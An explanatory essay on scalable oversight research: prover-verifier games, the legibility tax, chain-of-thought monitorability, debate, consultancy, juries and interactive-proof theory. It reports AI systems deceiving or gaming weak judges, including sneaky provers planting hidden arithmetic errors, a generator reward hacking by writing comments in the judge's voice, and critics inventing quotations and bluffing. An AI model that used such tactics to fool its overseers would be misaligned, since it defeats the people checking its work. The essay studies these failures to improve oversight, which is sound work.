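OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives the example of a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover worked out Shawna's age correctly and then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, it wrote that Shawna was 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are right, so a reader can catch the mistake only by checking the problem and seeing that the first 5 should be a 3.

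The game aims for two properties named in the theory of interactive proofs. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover always gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, whichever prover of the same type wrote it. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game, in which provers can write anything, reaches a stable outcome only if both properties hold. Real models don't meet the proof's assumptions, so the researchers measured how close the models came to having both properties.

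The results depended on the details of the reward. One version gave a helpful prover a fixed penalty for any wrong answer and a sneaky prover a fixed penalty for any right one. It worked badly, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect this was because the two roles quickly developed different writing styles, which let the verifier tell which role had written a solution without checking the arithmetic. The version that worked best also penalised any solution that the verifier found less convincing than average, whether or not it suited the prover's role.

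### The legibility tax

For comparison, the researchers trained the same prover only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, included several ways of solving each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. The researchers then collected about 16,000 judgements from people who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on these highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

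The helpful prover's solutions became more accurate and easier to judge from round to round. By the end, people judged them as accurately as they judged the solutions of the starting model, which had learned from human-written ones. But Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover reached only about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. OpenAI says the game achieved half the improvement of training for correctness alone, which would put the starting model at about 40%.

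The missing 20 points are the legibility tax. They are an example of what Leike, in the 2022 post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, calls a performance tax, a loss of performance compared with an unaligned model. Leike warns that such taxes discourage developers from adopting alignment methods, especially in a competitive market.

Whether legibility is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how many wrong answers the overseer accepts and how much harm they do. Suppose, with invented figures, that she reads 100 illegible solutions, of which 80 are right. She accepts 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, leaving her with 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones. With 100 legible solutions, only 60 are right, but she accepts 95% of those and 10% of the wrong ones, leaving her with 57 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Legibility halves the number of wrong answers she accepts, but she must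 find another way to answer 39 questions instead of 20. That extra work is worthwhile if a wrong answer could kill a patient, but not if the questions are homework.

The human tests support only part of this account. The wrong solutions in the main test were mostly ordinary mistakes, since nobody had asked the prover to mislead. Kirchner and colleagues showed people the sneaky prover's solutions only in a pilot study with ten participants. They caught fewer errors in later rounds, which is consistent with the flaws becoming subtler. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result.

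The problems were also easy enough that most adults could solve them in a few minutes, so the 45-second limit created most of the difficulty. The test therefore resembles the situation that concerns Shlegeris, in which overseers lack time, and provides less evidence about work that an overseer couldn't check however long she spent on it.

#### How weak can the verifier be?

The method worked when the verifier had been trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier's share was one ten-thousandth, training became unstable. The prover's accuracy stayed low, and its solutions filled with empty phrases about "useful concepts" and errors such as giving a man's age in dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that such a small model cannot check the solutions at all, so the prover learns to get high scores from it in ways unrelated to mathematics.

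More surprisingly, a verifier as large as the prover also failed. The prover's solutions became accurate but hard to read, and the verifier did not get better at resisting tricks. This may be because a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. Poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

Within the range of sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack each verifier. After the first round, none fooled a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps, but a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable until the fifth round.

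If systems keep improving, a developer can enlarge the verifier along with the prover to keep the gap between them in the workable range. But human ability stays the same, so people may no longer be able to check work that a larger verifier can. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that legibility to a small model carried over to people, and they tested this only on school arithmetic.

### A separate translator

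The ordinary game requires one model to find the answer and write it up clearly in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues thought this might overstate the unavoidable loss of performance. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a readable solution. Kim and Lee built such a system two years later.

Kim and Lee first trained a *solver* only for correctness and then left it unchanged. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier and earns a reward only if it keeps the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator tries to write a convincing case for a wrong answer. It is given the right answer so that it knows what to avoid without solving the problem. They also changed the definition of completeness so that the solver may get some problems wrong, but the verifier must still accept every correct solution.

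| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Translator | 56.9% |
| Prover in an ordinary game | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy has vanished, mostly because the translator is designed to keep the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. It matters more whether the translator's solutions are easier to check, and the evidence for that is thin. The translations became shorter and more orderly, and the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people.

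The ordinary prover's low score may also exaggerate the benefit. That prover had to write its solution for the verifier immediately, while the translator could start from the solver's finished reasoning. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the lack of a private draft could be another main cause of the tax. The experiment also used small models that were old by 2026, with about 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier. It again covered only school arithmetic. When Kim and Lee tried a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters, they saw little improvement in legibility.

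A translator also has to write up the solver's wrong answers, which here were 43% of the total. Once the system is in use, nobody tells the translator which answers are wrong. It has learned to present any answer convincingly, so the overseer depends entirely on the verifier or her own judgement to reject the wrong ones.

### Is the translation faithful to the reasoning?

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the original, so the translator may invent a new argument for it. If a solver finds that 8,051 is divisible by 83 by trying one prime after another, the translator may instead present the neater argument that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which factors as 83 × 97. This does no harm when the reader can check the new argument, just as it did not matter how the AI had found a path through the maze.

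The original reasoning matters when the reader cannot fully check the new argument. Suppose a medical system recommends surgery because its training data came from a hospital that earned more by operating. A translator could keep the recommendation but replace the reasoning with a summary of clinical trials. The patient would see plausible reasons that had played no part in the advice, and she would lose her best chance of noticing the bias. A developer looking for signs that a system is pursuing a goal of its own has the same problem, because a translation that keeps only the answer may remove the passages she needs to read.

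She could ask for the original reasoning instead. Many language models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. But Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) found in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that reading the steps does not reliably reveal which of them mattered. They restarted small models 50 times from each step of the models' reasoning and measured the share of restarts that reached the original final answer. A step counts as important if it changes that share a lot.

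In one geometry problem, the model's reasoning twice raised the possibility of a mistake. Only the second remark, about the coordinates of a single point, made a difference. It raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%, though the two remarks look equally important on the page. Language models asked to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the best score the measurements allowed. A model trained for the task did fairly well on reasoning that led to wrong answers but poorly on reasoning that led to right ones.

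The answer may also depend little on some of the written reasoning. When Du and colleagues let a small model reason at length, the share of responses that were already likely to end correctly at the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Most of the improvement came from these responses rather than from ones that recovered along the way. An overseer reading such a response would be studying steps that hardly affected the answer.

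### How much of the work can a weaker model use?

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether weaker models could use the reasoning that stronger ones write. They collected 84,396 *reasoning traces*, or written chains of thought, from 12 openly available models. The models worked on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from a law school admission test. The researchers left out leading commercial models because their developers release only summaries, which already reword the reasoning.

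The researchers cut each trace off at many points and asked two small models to finish the problem from there. *Transfer utility* is the average accuracy of the small models over all these points:

transfer utility = average over *x* of (share of problems the weak model gets right after the first *x*% of the trace)

Suppose a weak model sees 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and then all of a trace, and gets the right answer from 60% onwards. It is right at three of the five points, so the trace scores 0.6. A trace that skips the steps a weak model needs would score lower, even if it led the strong model to the right answer. The measure uses only problems that all the strong models solved, so a strong model does not lose points for being wrong.

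A trace could also score well by stating the answer in its first line, which would teach the reader nothing. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis without the part of each trace after the answer appeared, and the ranking of the models stayed much the same. They also measured how evenly the useful information was spread over the trace. Models that scored well on transfer utility tended to score worse on this.

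More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility. The rank correlation was −0.39, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites, and differences in length explained almost none of it. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the highest accuracy, 81%, but came 11th of 12 for transfer utility. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was the third most accurate model and had the highest transfer utility. So a strong model can write reasoning that weaker models can use, but reasoning this useful tends to be long.

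#### Does transfer utility predict successful checking?

Finishing a half-written solution is a different task from finding the mistake in a complete one, so Roytburg and colleagues gave small models whole traces and asked whether the answers were correct. Some traces contained natural errors. In others, a larger model had inserted a wrong answer partway through and changed the rest to match.

The table gives rank correlations, across the strong models, between transfer utility and the small monitor's *precision* on the inserted errors. Precision is the share of the traces the monitor flagged that were wrong.

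| Task | Correlation with precision | After allowing for length |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.77 | −0.09 |

In mathematics, the monitor also caught more of the errors in traces with high transfer utility. On the logic puzzles, it raised fewer false alarms but caught no more errors. In science, the apparent benefit came entirely from the length of the traces, and with natural errors the correlation was negative. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the small models lacked the scientific facts they needed and could not work them out from the trace. Recchia's volunteers had a similar problem with contract law.

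The monitor also found natural errors much harder to spot than inserted ones in traces from GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model. Its F1 score for spotting errors fell from 0.83 on inserted errors to 0.47 on natural ones. With Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces, it fell only from 0.93 to 0.80. A test with only inserted errors would have made GPT-OSS-120B look much easier to oversee than it was. The comparison between inserted and natural errors isn't exact, because natural errors occur on harder problems.

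These results are correlations across only 12 models, and no people took part. They don't show that training a model for higher transfer utility would make its work easier to check.

### Is the tax avoidable?

Developers have rarely trained models for legibility, so some of the loss in performance may reflect a lack of effort. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, added a reward for reasoning that another model could use. During training, they cut off a model's reasoning somewhere between 30% and 90% of the way through and passed it to a smaller model. The first model received extra reward if the smaller one finished with the right answer. Compared with the usual reward, this raised accuracy slightly on a set of competition problems, from 76.2% to 77.0%, and from 11.6% to 14.8% on a harder set.

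However, the smaller model only had to continue the reasoning. It never had to reject a wrong solution, and nobody tried to deceive it. The training rewarded something close to completeness but not soundness, which is what makes the prover-verifier game difficult. Lee and colleagues also did not measure whether the reasoning became easier for people to follow.

The link between ability and legibility also varies during training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that as one small model got better at mathematics, its mathematical reasoning became easier to monitor, but for another model the relationship was negative. The −0.39 therefore describes a tendency in one group of models rather than a general rule.

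Legibility sometimes requires longer reasoning rather than a loss of accuracy. Long reasoning takes more compute, so developers train models to shorten it, and the shorter version may omit steps that a reader needs. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B to shorten its reasoning. Another language model then rated how complete and readable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. On hard science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

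Further training rewarded reasoning that made the model's final output easier to predict, so the text had to contain what mattered for the answer. This recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the savings in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings. The scores were high throughout, though, and a language model's opinion that a text is readable is weaker evidence than a person catching an error in it.

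Other changes in how developers build models may work against legibility. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* that better basic training and some design changes improve what OpenAI's models can do without writing out their reasoning. Training by reward and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. They call these imperfect indicators but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers had already said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. If a model does not write down its reasoning, a translator has only the answer to work from.

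### Explanations scored without a human

When the reasoning stays inside the network, another model can try to explain what the network is doing. Researchers at Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for overseeing AI, trained a model to describe individual *neurons*, the units whose activity makes up a network's computation. A description might be "responds to dates in historical texts".

A computer can score this description without human judgment. Another language model reads it and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to various passages of text, and the score is higher the more closely these predictions match the neuron's actual responses. The researchers generated many descriptions, kept those with high scores and trained a specialised explainer on them. The explainer had about 8 billion parameters, but its descriptions scored higher than those of GPT-4, a much larger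 general model. An overseer's assistant may therefore not need to match the system in general ability if developers can train it on plenty of examples of its one task.

This score has an advantage over the approval of a human reader or a weak verifier because it tests the explanation against what happened in the network. A fluent but false description would lead to bad predictions. The explainer can still exploit the method somewhat by writing descriptions that suit the predicting model better than they suit people. The Transluce researchers expected some of this. They compared the explainer's descriptions with human-written ones and, after reading a sample, judged that higher scores went with better descriptions.

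Knowing when a neuron responds is far from enough to tell whether surgery is the right advice. The approach works for claims about the system that a computer can test with little computation, such as the claim that a certain input makes it give harmful advice. It is much harder to apply to flaws subtle enough to fool expert programmers, because no one can reliably label the examples. Using the scores to train the system would bring back the sneaky prover's incentive, because the system could learn to behave in ways that the explainer describes wrongly.

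The researchers propose testing a complete oversight assistant by checking whether a person who has used it can answer questions about the system correctly. This would measure what the overseer has understood rather than how satisfied she is with the explanation.

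## Does adding an opposing system help a weak judge?

In the prover-verifier game, the verifier has to find the false step in a sneaky solution by itself. Debate adds a second system, about as able as the first, that is rewarded for showing the judge where the first went wrong. Similarly, a patient whose surgeon recommends an operation might ask another surgeon to argue against it. She may not know that the trial behind the recommendation left out people with her heart condition, but the second surgeon may know this and has a reason to tell her.

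### A consultancy and a debate, turn by turn

In a typical consultancy, the system (the *consultant*) argues for the answer the researchers assigned it and responds to the judge's questions. After a few exchanges, the judge picks an answer. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

In a debate, two systems receive opposite answers to defend. Each writes an opening argument without seeing the other's. They then read each other's arguments and respond, usually for two or three rounds. The judge reads the whole exchange before deciding. Developers who use debate for training reward the debater that the judge sides with.

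One of the debates Carro and colleagues staged was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. One debater argued that the United States had banned such flights and so held back an existing market. The other argued that the government had paid for exploratory research and then dropped the idea as unworkable. The first debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. A reader who knows nothing about American aviation policy may well remember Concorde, and can then see what is wrong with the other side's story. A lone consultant defending that story could have left Concorde out.

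For debate to work, the opponent has to find the flaw in an answer, and the judge has to be able to settle the narrower point the opponent raises. Arnesen, Rein and Michael, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), expect better debaters to produce better verdicts as long as models get better at refuting arguments as fast as they get better at making them. But an opponent can also invent a flaw in a sound answer. In Willis's chess test, one reader chose the liar's move despite having an honest adviser to consult.

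### Hidden stories, 2022 to 2024

Much of the early evidence came from questions about short stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael explains that the debaters could show the judge certified quotations. Researchers hoped the judge would then do as well as someone who had read the story.

Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate worked better than consultancy in this set-up when the debaters were people, but not when they were GPT-4. Khan and colleagues used stronger model debaters and got the 88% accuracy for human judges described earlier, and 76% for model judges. Arnesen and colleagues then improved judges' accuracy further by training debaters against copies of themselves.

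Debate's advantage weakened when the judge could see the text. Elasky and colleagues suggest that the debaters had been helping partly by finding evidence for the judge. Parrish and colleagues had already found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about stories. In 2024 Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller on these problems, and judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered without help.

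Experiments that hide nothing from the judge are closer to the problem of scalable oversight, because the overseer of a much more able system may see all the evidence and still not understand it. When an experiment instead hides the story from the judge, the judge can still understand a quotation from it.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2026. One copy of a strong model, the *proposer*, wrote a solution to a problem. Another copy, the *critic*, read the solution and stated whether it agreed. Both then made two speeches, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version was the same without the critic. Neither copy had to defend an answer it would not have chosen, so the comparison is fairer to consultancy than most earlier ones.

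The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must work out a rule from example grids and produce the right output grid. The table gives the gain from debate over consultancy in points of macro-F1, the score that an overseer cannot raise by approving everything. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the solution itself.

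| Debaters / judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
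| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The small figures in the last two rows could be due to chance. Where debate did help, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected about as many right solutions as before.

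A pair gained only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked whether the critic's objection was correct. In the last two rows, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge. The gpt-oss judge checked far less after reading a critic's objection and tended to summarise both sides' arguments. Checking was easier than solving for all five pairs, so this did not predict which ones would gain.

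In the three successes, each judge scored within three points of the critic's own score after hearing the critic. A developer could therefore have done about as well by recording whether the critic agreed and dropping the judge. The judge is useful only if it would catch a critic that lies, and no critic in this experiment was told to lie.

#### One critique is nearly enough

The later speeches added nothing measurable. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a shorter procedure of one answer, one independent critique and one verdict. They say the extra speeches might still be useful in training, which they did not test. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant, which meant more advocacy but no criticism, brought no clear gain with the larger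 judge and made the smaller one worse.

Debate's advantage over consultancy depended heavily on the judge. When Elasky and colleagues gave the first pair's transcripts to a judge as large as the debaters, the advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the score with consultancy rose from 69 to 81 while the score with debate stayed at about 84. Even with the original judge, simpler instructions reduced the advantage to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate for that pair.

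Debate therefore seems to help most when the judge is clearly weaker than the critic but can still check what the critic says. A wider gap increases the critic's advantage but makes the judge worse at checking. Five pairs are too few to show where the second effect outweighs the first, and the researchers call their condition a hypothesis.

### Debate with human judges

Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgements in five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three turns of at most 100 words each, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. For the main result, 92 people chose between the statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not rise in the consultancy experiment, which had 80 people.

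The changes of mind are more informative than the averages. After a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. Random switching would also have produced some net improvement, because more people started out wrong than right, but a ratio of 19 to 4 would be unusual. After a consultancy, 16 people switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, but average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, a bigger increase than after debate.

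So the debates moved people towards the truth, but not close to an expert's level. With only 92 people, the true accuracy after the debate could still be 50%, the same as guessing. Carro and colleagues did not test experts, but they took the true statements from reliable specialist sources, so a specialist might score close to 100%. Measured against a score of 100%, the performance loss is 42 points and debate recovered about 28% of the gap.

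Debate looks even worse when compared with simply trusting a model's answer. Several of the weaker models that Carro and colleagues used as judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Flash got 93% right before any debate. A person who asked it and believed the reply would have done far better than the people who read the debates. But that reply would be worthless if the model were deceptive, and every debate included a deceptive debater. The 57.6% is best read as a score under deception, which makes it mildly encouraging.

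The hidden stories in Khan's experiment probably account for much of the difference in people's performance, since a debater could settle a point with a genuine quotation. Carro's judges had to decide between two confident accounts that they could check only against what they already knew. The judges' own confidence was some guide to their accuracy, though. Among people who judged these debates, including those who later discussed them in groups, judgements made with at least 75% confidence were correct 74% of the time.

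#### Models as judges

The results for model judges were mixed. When the researchers gave them no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Models that already know the facts have little to learn from a debate and can still do worse after one. Carro and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet 4 was too close in ability to the debaters to benefit, and that the small models were too weak to evaluate the arguments. They did not vary the gap in ability systematically, so this is a guess, but it agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found.

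### Training against an opponent

The model that Wen and colleagues trained on people's approval learned to make its wrong answers more convincing. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a system learns to exploit errors in the signal that rewards it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent prevents it. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.)

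Researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. In the baseline, a generator wrote a solution and received a higher reward the more often the judge approved it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of the judge's votes that the generator lost. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

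Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The generator had learned to write comments in the judge's voice, and about 90% of its solutions contained them well before the halfway point of training. With a critic, accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed there.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
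| Known right answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the right answers, but the gap was less than five points, so the gain was only about two points. Kenton and colleagues consider stable accuracy during training more important than this gain. That seems right, because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

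In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored longer ones. Limiting objections to 150 words fixed this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. They report that in another team's experiment, the generator became more accurate while the critic learned to win with baseless criticism.

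#### A weaker judge

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. This judge gave in faster, even with a critic present. Letting the generator answer the critic raised accuracy close to the normal judge's level with a single critique. This result, from the weakest judge, is the only one here that favours longer debates.

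The extra round improved the training signal but did not produce an honest exchange. The critic made up quotations and bluffed, and the generator replied in capital letters and made various accusations against it.

Another trial shows that the critic was held back by the difficulty of persuading a weak judge. It learned to classify solutions accurately when the researchers trained it on the right answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

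#### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same question in 2026 without training any models. It generated 50 solutions to each problem and calculated what would happen if a developer kept the ones the judge rated highest. On programming problems, selecting more strictly by the judge's ratings made the chosen solutions less accurate. Showing the judge a critic's objections removed this effect, but choosing the most effective objections made no clear difference.

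Kenton and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that critics that did not learn alongside the generator were no better than no critic. The two findings may be compatible. Picking the best of 10 or 20 solutions puts much less pressure on a judge than a long training run does, and Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may matter only once the generator has learned to beat the ordinary critic. Arcadia's experiment used only 28 problems, and adding a rebuttal lowered accuracy on formal proofs.

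### Letting the advisers settle it

Perhaps a weak judge should not have to choose between two strong advocates. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows an idea from human mediation. Two consultants answer a question independently. If they disagree, they look for the *crux*, the premise or step that causes their disagreement, and each may then keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge reads the exchange and answers.

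The researchers tried this on 620 expert-level questions that one consultant had got right and the other wrong.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Better consultant alone | 64.6% |

Exactly one consultant was right each time, so choosing between them at random would have scored 50%. Debate did no better than that. Disagreement resolution did, but because of the consultants rather than the judge. In the cases that Jiang and colleagues analysed, the consultants reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Trusting the better consultant would still have worked slightly better than disagreement resolution.

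Here the judge defers to a pair of systems. That may be a sensible way to get answers from honest advisers, and Jiang and colleagues say they assume the consultants are honest. But when both consultants settle on the wrong answer, which the researchers call an *agreement trap*, the judge has almost no chance of noticing. The benefit over debate also disappeared with stronger judges, who did slightly better with debates. For oversight, the crux is probably the most useful part, provided the judge sees it before the consultants agree. A patient whose two surgeons have narrowed their dispute to a single blood test can ask about that test.

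### Exploiting the judge's mistakes

Random mistakes by a judge do limited damage in training, because they favour neither side for long. Systematic mistakes are worse because a debater can learn to exploit them, for example by supplying long answers or official-sounding statistics to a judge that always falls for them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata called this danger *judge hacking* in 2026. According to Carro and colleagues, the three show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and propose diverse juries as a remedy.

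A jury works if its members make different mistakes. Suppose that three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three fall for the same trick, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, and a debater who knows the trick can use it on all of them at once. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives the general formula. For *K* judges who each err with probability ε, and whose errors have an average correlation of ρ,

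variance of the panel's error = (1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

With five judges and no correlation, the variance is a fifth of a single judge's. With a correlation of 0.8, it is still 84% of a single judge's. The real juries in *SLMJury* also gained little from adding judges. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of ten three-member juries drawn from the top five judges was right 89.61% of the time.

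Differences between human judges may be more useful. Carro and colleagues sorted their human judges into groups of three who had read the same debate. The groups' majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, and weighting votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy further. These are the best human results in the study, although the groups existed only in the analysis.

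The researchers' model juries mostly failed to help, and juries of seven did no better than juries of three. The researchers told some members to start from a true belief and others from a false one. When all the members were copies of one model, a member in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one (26% of the time versus 18% in juries of three). In juries that mixed several models, the pattern reversed, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member juries from 58% to 64%. The mixed juries also had varied personas, so the improvement may not come from mixing models.

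None of these juries faced a debater that had trained against them. Carro and colleagues point out that their debaters argued fixed statements, so the experiment measures how juries do on average, not how they would do against the claims most likely to fool them. A developer could try to pick judges whose mistakes overlap as little as possible, but *SLMJury* notes that this requires knowing which questions each judge gets wrong, which the developer won't know once the system is in use.

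## What does theory guarantee, and on what assumptions?

Experiments on debate and juries show how particular judges did with particular systems. A mathematical proof can cover every system, including one far more able than its overseer, if its assumptions hold. The proofs about oversight come from the theory of *interactive proofs*, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it does not trust.

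An interactive proof can let a colour-blind woman confirm a difference in colour that she cannot see, without having to trust the person who claims it exists. Suppose she has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend insists that one is red and the other green. She shows him the balls, hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. He can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

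Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a verifier can check a very wide range of computations by questioning a single prover. But his result needs an exact mathematical description of the task, and nobody has one for human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem is false for tasks that depend on a "black box", something one can consult but not look inside.

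### Two provers and one flaw in 1,000 steps

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) added a second prover to argue against the first. They proved that a judge limited to *polynomial time* can settle any question in the class PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. Polynomial time means the judge's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE contains every question that a computer could answer with memory that is limited in the same way, however long the computer takes.

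One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A program could try every possible game, reusing the same memory, but this would take an astronomically long time. Two perfect players can settle the question by playing one game, and a novice can count the score.

A smaller example shows where the saving comes from. Suppose one debater, the *defender*, claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are really 168. Its argument has 1,000 steps, each labeling one number from 0 to 999 as prime or not. The one flawed step labels 899 (29 × 31) as prime. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has only a 2% chance of finding the flaw.

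A *challenger*, an opponent that knows where the flaw is, can lead the judge to it by repeated halving. The defender must say how many primes are in each half of the range, and answers 95 below 500 and 74 from 500 upwards. The challenger disputes the second figure, so the defender must split that half in two, and they continue this way until only the number 899 is left, after about ten exchanges. The judge only has to add up subtotals and test whether 899 is prime. An argument of a million steps would take about 20 exchanges.

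Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. In one of their protocols, the defender writes down the result of every step, and the challenger writes down the number of the step it disputes. If the argument consists of *s* elementary steps with two inputs each, the judge needs to read at most

log₂(s) + 3 bits

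where a bit is a single 0 or 1. She reads log₂(s) bits to find the disputed step, one for its claimed result and two for its inputs. That makes 13 bits for 1,024 steps and about 23 for a million.

More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any question debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs is only proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. They estimate around 20 bits for a question a million bits long, so in theory the judge's time is hardly a constraint. But the result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the challenger always knows which step to dispute. They leave open how many bits the judge would need with realistic debaters.

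Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that their comparison with complexity theory was only an analogy. Debate works in practice only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they thought this had to be tested by experiment.

### When nobody can find the flaw

In 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics problems, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can make lying easier by giving a long argument that both sides know is flawed, but in which neither can find the flaw.

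*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. Suppose the defender claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two very large primes. The defender divides all the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that the claim is false. But to win by halving, the challenger has to point to a range that contains a factor, and no publicly known method can find the factors of such a number in a practical amount of time. With a small number like 8,051, the challenger could point to the range containing 83.

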